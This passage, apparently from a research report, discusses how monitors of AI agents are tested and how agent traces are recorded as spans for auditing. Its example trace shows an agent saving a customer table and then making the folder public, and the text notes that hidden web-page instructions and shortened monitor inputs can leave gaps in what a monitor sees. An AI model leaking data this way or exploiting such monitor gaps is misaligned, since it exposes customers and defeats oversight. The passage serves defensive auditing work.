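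Another part of AgentMonBench works like a planted-evidence test. The researchers made five changes to a program that contradict its documentation but pass its existing tests, and asked the monitors to find them. Organising the evidence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changes from 0.46 to 0.67.

### Recording steps as spans

To name a step or remove it cleanly, a reviewer needs to know where it begins and ends. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, present A2E, which runs agents on test tasks and records their work as spans. A span is one operation with a start time, an end time, a status and a link to the parent operation that started it. The format comes from OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software. The sales-report trace might look like this:

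| Span | Parent | Operation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Agent run | Prepare the sales report and share the charts |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | Plan the report |
| 3 | 2 | Tool call | Save the customer table in the report folder |
| 4 | 1 | Model call | Plan how to share the charts |
| 5 | 4 | Tool call | Create a public link to the report folder |

Spans divide a trace into operations, much as the section table divides a Windows program into sections. The reviewer can cite "spans 3 and 5" instead of token positions, and can add up token scores by operation. If a span holds both a call and its result, the reviewer can remove the two together. The parent links also let the reviewer search whole branches of the trace first, then the operations inside the highest-scoring branch.

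Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the trace as a causal account of the agent's behaviour, but a parent link records only what started an operation. In the table, no link connects spans 3 and 5, because they came from different model calls, but the reviewer can connect them by the folder name that appears in both. An instruction hidden on a web page can also influence an action many spans later without being its parent.

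Many traces lack information that attribution needs. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) scored existing traces on whether someone could reconstruct the agent's decisions from them, and none met the conditions for replaying a decision under changed circumstances. Its method can return "insufficient evidence", which a locator forced to name a step cannot do. To trace a flag, a reviewer also needs the exact text the monitor received and the monitor's prompt and model version. If the software shortened a long tool result before passing it to the monitor, a reviewer working from the full trace could highlight a passage the monitor never received.
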